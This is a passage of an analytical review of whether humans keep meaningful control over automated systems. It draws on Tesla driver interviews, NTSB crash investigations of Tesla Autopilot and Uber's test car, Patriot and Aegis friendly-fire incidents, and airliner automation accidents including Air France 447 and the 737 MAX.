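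Even a complete count of crashes would leave out the times a driver took over and prevented one. If drivers using level 2 systems prevented 999 of every 1,000 potential crashes, the reports would include only the one that happened. Supervision would look like a failure, and no one could tell from the reports whether drivers were getting better or worse at it.

### What Tesla drivers say

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, used interviews to judge whether people have meaningful human control over cars in daily use. For an earlier project, Sina Nordhoff had interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, the test version of the more capable system. The video interviews averaged 78 minutes. The team left out four in German and analysed the other 99.

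To assess tracing, they looked for evidence that drivers knew they had to stay alert with their hands on the wheel, were able to step in, and accepted responsibility. They took these requirements from Tesla's own instructions. Their counts are of people whose answers fitted a theme:

- 39 said they drove with both hands on the wheel, and 13 with one.
- 17 described watching their surroundings, and 26 said their alertness depended on which system they were using.
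- 28 said their readiness to step in depended on the system.
- 19 explicitly agreed that they had to keep control and responsibility.

The interviews were open-ended, people could skip questions they had already covered, and one person could count towards several themes, so these figures are not survey percentages. The last figure does not mean that the other 80 drivers rejected responsibility.

Drivers tended to describe themselves as more careful with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot. They used Full Self-Driving Beta on city streets and trusted it less, and one was "hyper aware" with it. On Autopilot, which they mostly used on motorways, many relaxed. One person looked at the scenery and described "enjoying the ride versus driving", and another would "jiggle the wheel a little bit to make the prompt go away". If these accounts are accurate, drivers were less ready to take over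 from the system they trusted more. City streets also demand more attention than motorways, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of trust from that of the road.

Nobody in the published extracts tried to shift the blame to the car. One driver expected to "lose in court" if he blamed Autopilot, though this does not show that he thought he would deserve to lose. Like George and colleagues' results, the extracts suggest that drivers can accept responsibility for a job they do not always do.

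To assess tracking, the team searched the interviews for mentions of four safety features and checked whether each feature had behaved as Tesla described and whether the driver had felt safe. More than 80% of mentions of lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a more mixed record. Drivers praised them for preventing crashes, but also described "phantom braking", when the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and a failure to react to debris on the road. Some features frightened people even when they worked as Tesla intended. One driver, for example, disliked how close the car came to parked vehicles while it stayed correctly in its lane.

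Suryana and colleagues concluded that the two systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control. They blamed the technology's failures in bad weather, in glare and on poorly marked roads, and a design that lets drivers disengage from driving when all seems well. In their view, telling drivers they are responsible cannot keep them attentive.

That conclusion is plausible, but parts of the method support it poorly. The team chose to assess the driver for tracing because Tesla assigns responsibility to the driver. An engineer could meet the tracing condition just as well, but by accepting Tesla's choice, the team ruled out the possibility that the company is responsible. They also counted keeping hands on the wheel as a form of knowledge, although a driver may know the rule and ignore it. Saying "I'm always ready to take over" is weak evidence of ability, since the takeover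 experiments found large differences between people who had received the same warning.

Their test of tracking has a similar problem. A product can easily behave as described if the company promises little. A driver's feeling of safety may also be a bad standard, because a car that drove smoothly but too fast could satisfy many people. The theory is about reasons that matter morally, including those of pedestrians.

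The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited drivers through online Tesla groups and referrals, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly by their safety scores. These drivers probably knew more about the system than the average owner and liked it more, and they may have wanted to defend it. For these reasons, their admissions of inattention are more credible than their claims to be careful, and the interviews can't show how common either behavior is.

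### One drift in three sets of records

Some drivers quoted by Suryana and colleagues said that automation made them more attentive, because they no longer had to make constant small corrections and could look further down the road. In Mueller and colleagues' study, cameras recorded drivers looking away more as the weeks passed. These findings do not strictly conflict, since the drivers were different and the cameras covered only the seconds around a reminder. Video is better evidence of where drivers looked, because people are unreliable at reporting their own lapses. Interviews are more useful for learning what drivers thought the car would do and why they felt able to look away.

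Suppose engineers, testers and interviewers had all studied the car that drifted towards the motorcyclist at the roadworks. The developer's log would record one intervention, which came too late. Testers could stage the same roadworks thirty times and report how often the car gave no alert. The driver could tell an interviewer that he was usually careful and had believed the car could detect the lane. Anyone deciding whether to blame him would need all this evidence for the same few seconds, and would also need to know where he was looking and how long he would have needed to react.

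Suryana and colleagues recommend that future studies combine interviews with data from the car. Some of that data already exists. Tesla told users of the Beta that their cars would send the company driving data linked to each vehicle. Outside researchers rarely see such records for ordinary journeys, and investigators usually obtain them only after a serious injury.

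## Car crashes analysed for gaps in control

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines three crashes to find out whether anyone was in control of the cars. It applies the Delft theory's tracking and tracing conditions, using early official reports, Tesla's owner's manual and, for the third crash, police statements in the press. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published full reports on the first two crashes, which correct several details. The NTSB names a "probable cause" for each crash but does not assign legal blame.

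### A lorry across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. It was going 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer without slowing and passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver.

Tesla had not designed the car to detect crossing traffic, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car therefore gave no warning and did not brake. Calvert and colleagues wrote that an impaired sensor seemed to have caused the problem, although in their own table of the crashes they listed the system as working as designed. An impaired sensor would be a fault in one car, whereas the design limit applied to other cars of the same model.

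The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use automatic steering only on "highways and limited-access roads". This highway had junctions and private driveways, but the car let the driver switch on Autopilot there. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, pointed out that the road was arguably a highway and that very few owners read the manual.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven reminders. Six reached a first chime, but none reached the second, louder one. His last action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. He and the other driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but he neither braked nor steered. Calvert and colleagues listed his state as unknown. The NTSB concluded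 that he was inattentive but could not establish why.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system where Tesla advised against it. Calvert and colleagues do not discuss the lorry driver's failure to give way.

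In September 2016 Tesla changed the timing of its reminders and began locking drivers out of automatic steering after three warnings. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings, and the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, when another driver died after his Tesla hit a lorry's trailer with Autopilot on.

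### A pedestrian with a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a test driver behind the wheel. Calvert and colleagues class it as level 2. That is doubtful because the software did all the driving on its mapped routes, including lane changes and junctions. However, the operator had to watch the road, as a level 2 driver must.

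The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Changes the classification repeatedly, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Is looking down |
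| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator has taken the wheel | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Is off | Brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If, after that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gradually.

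The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, because it shut down whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber required the operator to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the car's interface and had not used either of her phones before the crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Phone records later showed that she had been streaming a television programme.

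The final report also corrects Calvert and colleagues' account of the last second. They wrote that the operator braked less than a second before the collision, but she braked only after it. They also wrote that the software dismissed Herzberg as an anomaly, but it tracked her until the impact and never recognised her as a pedestrian.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. It had also cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash (Fortune, 2019), while General Motors' Cruise used two.

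### From assigned tasks to a control gap

In May 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries. Tesla's instructions required drivers to pay full attention and be ready to act immediately. Calvert and colleagues had no official report on the crash. They list the system's performance, the driver's state and the driver's actions as unknown. They mention only an unconfirmed possibility that the car followed unclear road markings.

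From the three crashes, they argue as follows:

1. **The cars had operational control.** They were steering and controlling their speed, and the drivers were not.
2. **Tracking failed.** People have moral, social and legal reasons to want a car to brake or swerve before it hits something, and these cars did not do so adequately.
3. **The drivers did not meet the tracing condition.** They could be expected to know that others might hold them responsible. But research shows that people monitor automation badly, so they probably did not understand the system's limits and their own well enough.
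4. **The designers did not meet it either.** They knew that their cars needed a driver's supervision, but used disclaimers to protect themselves from blame.
5. **So there was a control gap.** The car could not handle the situation, and the person who was supposed to step in could not do so either.

A list of assigned tasks would not reveal this gap, because every task is assigned: the car steers and brakes, and the driver watches and takes over when necessary. The list does not show whether the driver is able to watch and take over. Calvert and colleagues think their conclusion applies to cars at levels 1 to 3 in general, and they want developers and the authorities that approve vehicles to check for such gaps.

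In the Arizona crash, Uber's design relied on the operator to deal with an emergency, but the software did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. In the simulator studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over. The alert came too late for even a good operator to act, so the design depended entirely on her noticing the danger herself.

### What the Florida driver wanted

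Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply their distinction between immediate inputs and more general intentions to the Florida crash. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, but it could not respond to his intention to arrive safely. It detected neither the lorry nor his inability to intervene, so it took no other action to keep him safe, such as stopping in an emergency lane.

The NTSB's data suggest that the driver did respond to the car's reminders, although he has been described as failing to react to repeated requests to stay alert. The reminders never reached the second chime, so he must have touched the wheel enough to stop the warnings each time. If he had ignored the whole sequence, Autopilot would have stopped the car in its lane with the hazard lights flashing.

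This correction strengthens their argument. The car already had a procedure for an unresponsive driver, but a brief touch of the wheel was enough to keep that procedure from starting. In their terms, the car responded to an immediate input as if it showed that the driver was watching the road. Their proposed remedy would have been harder to carry out, though, because the right shoulder was only about 5 feet wide. Hart also warned that stopping in a traffic lane on a fast road could cause another serious collision.

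### Does a crash prove that tracking failed?

The cars did not brake suitably before they hit something, and Calvert and colleagues infer from this that tracking failed. The inference depends on what counts as suitable. If any braking that fails to prevent a crash is unsuitable, then every crash shows a loss of control. But Calvert and colleagues deny that conclusion, and they accept that human drivers might not have prevented these three crashes either.

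Suppose a child runs out from behind a van, three metres in front of a car. The car brakes immediately, as hard as its tyres allow, and still hits the child. It responded to the right reason but did not have enough room to stop. Neither a crash nor a good safety record is therefore enough to prove whether tracking worked.

The investigations provide better evidence. After the Florida crash, NHTSA tested a Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track. The Tesla's emergency braking prevented most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. In Arizona, the NTSB traced the software's failure to design features that would also have affected its response to other people crossing there. These findings show, independently of the deaths, that tracking failed in the first two cases. The paper gives no such evidence for the California crash, so its conclusion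 about that car is a guess.

Uber's engineers wanted the Arizona car to avoid violent manoeuvres caused by false alarms, and the software did what they had designed it to do. The car was therefore responding to some human reasons, but it gave this one priority over protecting a pedestrian when the two conflicted. Saying that the system followed the wrong reasons would be more accurate than saying, as Calvert and colleagues do, that it failed to follow human reasons.

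### What the drivers and designers understood

The claim that the drivers did not understand their cars is based mostly on research about drivers in general. Such research can show that many people overestimate a system or stop watching it, but not what a particular driver knew. The NTSB thought the Florida driver's habits indicated that he did not understand Autopilot's limits, but acknowledged that he might have known Tesla's guidance and ignored it.

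The Arizona operator is a clear counterexample on knowledge. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor. It also concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. This counts against a reply Calvert and colleagues could make, that they also require practical ability, or "know-how".

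Whether the operator could have stepped in therefore depends on whether she could have kept watching. Nobody can watch a quiet road perfectly for hours, but she could have put the phone away, and she had been looking down for long periods from early in the trip. She is easier to blame than the idea of a control gap suggests. Uber was also at fault, because it could have expected some operators to behave like this when working alone with little supervision. Arizona later prosecuted the operator.

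Disclaimers are weak evidence of what designers recognise. A company's lawyers may write one because everyone there knows people will blame the company for a crash. A disclaimer also comes from a company, while the tracing condition needs only one suitable individual. Most engineers who build self-driving cars can surely understand that others may blame them.

To show that designers failed to accept responsibility, one would want internal messages, minutes of safety meetings, or evidence about who had the authority to stop a test. The Arizona investigation comes closer to providing such evidence. Uber's test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune, and the NTSB found that it lacked staff with a background in safety management. These findings suggest that the company had not given anyone the job of acting on safety concerns, though individual engineers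 may still have felt responsible.

### Three crashes give no rate

Calvert and colleagues use the crashes to represent the many partly automated cars on the road, but selected them because they were serious and well publicised. Like NHTSA's crash reports, the sample leaves out drivers who took over in time, so it can show that control gaps occur but not how often.

Uber's records include many trips and incidents that a sample like this leaves out. Its test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death. Across all its test locations, the company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the software in control, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. These figures do not show that the design was safe, because nobody knows how often a pedestrian crossed in front of a car while its operator was looking away.

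After the Florida crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report crashes, incidents and the miles people drive with these systems on. Investigators had depended on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data, because no commercial tool could read it.

### What Calvert and Zgonnikov ask of regulators

Five years later, *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reported on a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The participants thought the same problems persisted at levels 2 and 3. Drivers trusted the systems too much, misunderstood their own role and sometimes did not know which mode the car was in. Manufacturers overstated what their cars could do, driving tests had not caught up with automation, and many cars lacked a backup for when the driver failed.

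The paper describes general agreement among the participants, but this is expert opinion, not new data about drivers. The workshop also opened with a presentation on the importance of meaningful human control, which may have influenced the discussion. The paper says a level 3 driver must stay vigilant at all times, although the SAE standard requires only that the driver be available to respond to a request.

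The participants' main proposals for regulation were to keep assessing drivers after they pass their test, with more simulator training, and to keep certifying cars as their software changes. Calvert and Zgonnikov add that regulators can no longer assess the driver and the car separately.

Further driver assessment might help people like the Florida driver, if he did misunderstand Autopilot. It would probably have done little for the Arizona operator, who had the training and had received a reward for her performance. Watching the recordings from her car would have revealed much more than an assessment.

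Assessing the driver and the car together is the most promising of these ideas. A regulator could require a month-long trial like the one by Mueller and colleagues, and also measure how often drivers were ready to take over. Certifying every software update would be harder to do well, because delays would also hold back improvements such as the new reminders Tesla introduced four months after the crash.

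## Accidents with air-defence missiles and airliners

Unlike most drivers, missile crews and airline pilots train for their jobs and rarely work alone. They have still failed at supervising machines, which suggests that training is not enough. Investigators have studied some of their worst failures in detail.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and a small crew in a van supervises. An operator must authorise a launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

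In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic signal to check whether it was friendly and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile.

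Several things had gone wrong before that minute began:

- **The classification was too broad.** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them.
- **The Tornado could not answer.** Its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit did not display. Procedures existed for flying with failed equipment, but the crew would have had to know about the failure to use them.
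- **The battery lacked a second way to check.** All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.
- **The battery was nearly cut off.** Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they followed their rules for self-defence. The board listed eight contributory factors, some British and some American. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had no single cause.

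### The F/A-18 over Iraq

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how an attempt to add human control contributed to White's death. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had crews put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

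On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

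US Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command wrote in its summary that two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, that their agreement made them "increasingly confident", and that the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same summary as stating that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", wording that is closer to Hawley's version. The published accounts do not establish whether the director meant to fire.

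The agreement between the batteries may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have fooled both. Theodore Postol of MIT suggested that neighbouring batteries had picked up each other's radar signals and created false targets, as MIT Technology Review reported. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes Patriot radars producing false missile tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft, and attributes the F/A-18 case to this.

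An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted, and Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Perhaps senior officers rejected the board's advice, but neither Hawley nor The Washington Post says so.

### Did the crews have ten seconds to object?

Mary Cummings has described the Patriot in these shootdowns as a level 6 system, which fires unless the crew objects in time, and has said the crew had about ten seconds to do so. The inquiries only partly support this account.

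| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| System's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| What the operators believed | A missile was coming at them and had not answered as a friend | Two batteries and the command post had detected the same missile |
| How the launch happened | The crew launched | The system fired once a launcher was ready, or the command post ordered the launch |
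| Level on the ten-step scale | Probably 5 (fires if a person approves) | 6 if Hawley is right, 5 if the command post meant to fire |
| Official view of the operators | They followed their rules | One board recommended a reprimand, but Central Command saw no need for discipline |

Other sources disagree about the mode. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a 2004 student presentation at MIT, Bertuccelli notes only that people "believed" the shootdowns had happened in automatic mode. In 2024 case studies for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. The British board's statement that the crew launched the missile is the best evidence for the Tornado case, since the board had witness statements from both countries.

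The ten-second figure may come from the Tornado case. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) says the crew had less than ten seconds, while the British board says they had a minute. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole time the track was on the screen and the time left after the system classified it. I would rely more on the board's figure, because Hawley mentions his in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

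If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did have to approve the launch, that requirement did not prevent the accident. Moving a weapon from level 6 to level 5 makes little difference if its operators have learned to approve whatever it proposes. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and found that operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but it was poorly suited to Iraq, where Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

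The board judged eight of those nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Including the two against friendly aircraft, the US batteries made 11 engagements, of which two (18%) were mistakes. (*Machine Failing* gives 25% by adding the F-16 incident, but in that case the aircraft fired at the battery.) Across all 41,000 friendly flights, the error rate was about one in 20,000. A weapon can identify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and still make a large share of its launches at friendly aircraft if enemies are rare. A crew deciding whether to fire needs the 18% figure, which nobody could have known at the time.

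Training crews to act fast also made sense, because a missile they fail to stop can kill the people they are protecting. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers.

In 2004 the general in charge of Patriot training, Michael Vane, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They found that:

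- operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying what it tracked, but engineers had not fully fixed this and trainers had not taught crews about it
- training emphasised routine drills, and crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat
- the army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions
- designers had left operators whatever the machine could not handle, without checking whether a person could do it.

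Bainbridge had earlier made the last of these points about industrial plants. The army's own board had already called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and blaming the army's reliance on that mode vindicates him. Vane had asked him to explain how the army got into this position rather than to reconstruct each launch again, and the full inquiry reports he used are classified. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and training, and a test in about 2006 also supports him. The army tried out new Patriot software with a crew training programme that his team watched, and mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent".

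After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still thought that training was too short and that people are very poor at supervising such machines however it is done. In his experience, officials thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" met the requirement for "positive human control".

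### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system does nearly the same job as the Patriot and can also fire automatically under supervision. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show that organisations can use similar machines very differently. Army guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The navy had several sailors work on identifying each aircraft, and warned in its training materials that parts of the system might fail.

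On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on their radar.

Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues therefore write that the system worked correctly and the crew failed to recognise its information. *Machine Failing* makes a good case that the design was also at fault. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out in combat by comparing altitudes from different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the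 1970s. The system may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone, and reassigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have seen the altitude of the descending Navy aircraft.

The comparison between the services is less clear than it looks. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 navy manual as evidence that sailors learned to doubt their equipment. The manual warns that the identification system may be faulty, but it also requires crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they receive no correct reply. The same assumption led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, and a person who has to apply it under pressure may do no better than a computer.

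There are also too few accidents to show which approach is safer, and the crews faced different enemies in different decades. In December 2024, a month after the CSET study came out, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The navy's investigation, released a year later, faulted the captain's decision to fire but also found that the ship had trained too little with the rest of its carrier group.

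### An autopilot change nobody noticed

Airline pilots usually have more time than missile crews, but automation can still mislead them. On 29 December 1972, as Eastern Air Lines flight 401 approached Miami, a light meant to confirm that the nose wheel was down did not come on. The wheel was down and the light had burned out, but the crew did not know this. They put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet over the Everglades while they looked into the problem. One of the pilots probably nudged the control column, which switched off the part of the autopilot that held the altitude and left the rest on. As the aircraft slowly descended in the dark, a single chime sounded at the flight engineer's station, but he had gone below to check the wheel. The aircraft crashed, killing 101 people.

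The NTSB gave the crew's failure to monitor their instruments in the last four minutes of the flight as the probable cause. It also found that the crew did not know how light a push on the controls could change the aircraft's path in that autopilot mode, although the airline's training met federal requirements. All three crew members and an Eastern maintenance specialist in the cockpit were busy with the nose wheel and its light. Having a fourth person there did not help, because the captain had not made sure that a pilot kept watching the instruments.

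### Air France 447 and the return to manual flight

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its speed sensors. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, which the pilots noticed at once. The flight controls also changed to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died.

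The French investigators found that the crew had made inappropriate control inputs, had not followed the procedure for unreliable speed readings and had never recognised the stall. They also found that the pilots had not trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable speed readings at high altitude. The stall warning made matters worse. It sounded continuously for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected it as invalid. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could then restart the warning.

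Kahn and colleagues use the crash of flight 447 to discuss Airbus's design, which sets hard limits so that in normal operation a pilot cannot make the aircraft exceed its safe range of speeds and angles. Boeing traditionally sets soft limits, which resist or warn the pilot but can be overridden. Pilots may come to depend on hard limits and get little practice at handling the situations those limits prevent. On flight 447, the pilots lost this protection just as flying became difficult.

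That is a real drawback, but it is little evidence of which philosophy is safer overall, because hard limits may have prevented many stalls that nobody counted. Kahn and colleagues themselves conclude that both approaches can work if the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to pilots, which they think Boeing failed to do on the 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to help prevent stalls. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly. Pilots could stop it by cutting off electric power to the tail's motor, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

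On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, just after take-off from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer. The first officer made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. On 10 March 2019 MCAS also forced down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Ethiopian crew knew more than the Indonesian crew had, because after the first crash the US regulator had told airlines how pilots should respond to this kind of fault. The crew cut the power, but they were flying too fast to turn the tail's manual wheel far enough. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Telling operators about a system therefore does not guarantee that they can control it.

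Investigators also disagreed about how much the crews had contributed. The Indonesian report listed the crew's coordination as a factor, along with the design, the missing information and poor maintenance. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, concentrated on MCAS, and the American and French agencies objected that it had neglected the crew's performance. Each country had an airline, a manufacturer or an engine-maker with a stake in the findings.

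In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unintended activation, but had tested that assumption without reproducing all the alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the two crashes and one earlier incident, the pilots' responses differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. A safety case that depends on how people react needs evidence that they react that way, so the takeover experiments matter to certification.

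### Were the three components met?

Horowitz and Scharre argue that meaningful human control over a weapon requires an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge that an attack is lawful, and effective control through design, testing and training. The crew that fired at the Tornado made a conscious but poorly informed decision, because they had enough information to satisfy their rules of engagement but not enough to identify the aircraft. According to Hawley, nobody consciously decided to fire at the F/A-18. Effective control failed in both cases because the classification criteria, the displays and the training all made the mistakes more likely.

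Horowitz and Scharre, who counted supervised air defences as meaningfully controlled, could treat these two incidents as exceptions, but the broad criteria and the habit of trusting the system were not limited to those two nights. Other crews had the same software and similar training, and they would probably have approved a false target too. In the nine good engagements, the target happened to be a real missile. If the third component failed, it failed across the whole Patriot force, even on days without accidents.

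The definition concerns weapons, but its components apply fairly easily to the 737 MAX. The Lion Air pilots made conscious decisions without knowing that MCAS existed, so they lacked the first two components. The Ethiopian pilots had more information but still lacked effective control at the speed they were flying. Pilots were expected to correct MCAS, but the people who understood it best worked at Boeing. The tracing condition is meant to rule out this split between knowledge and responsibility.

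### Judging decisions after the fact

Someone who knows that a blip was an airliner will find it hard to see how anyone took it for a fighter. Hawley accused the army board of showing this hindsight bias when it decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement. Any record of an accident contains some sign of what was about to happen, and investigators know which sign to look for because they already know the outcome.

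Hindsight can also mislead people who blame the design. Every machine has a long history of compromises, so anyone who looks far enough back will find one that seems to explain the accident. Warnings from before the accident are better evidence. Jaffe's argument over the altitude display and Hawley's 1992 paper are both examples, although Jaffe was recalling the argument years later. Between September 1987 and March 1988, months before the Vincennes fired, federal auditors had also interviewed people about weaknesses in the testing of Aegis.

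Investigators' findings also depend on where they look. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Military officers usually staff such investigations, and the study argues that they avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the system.

Successful interventions are even harder to study. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and recovered, and the French investigators could learn from some of those flights because airlines had reported them. Cases in which Patriot crews rechecked a track and held their fire may never have been counted.

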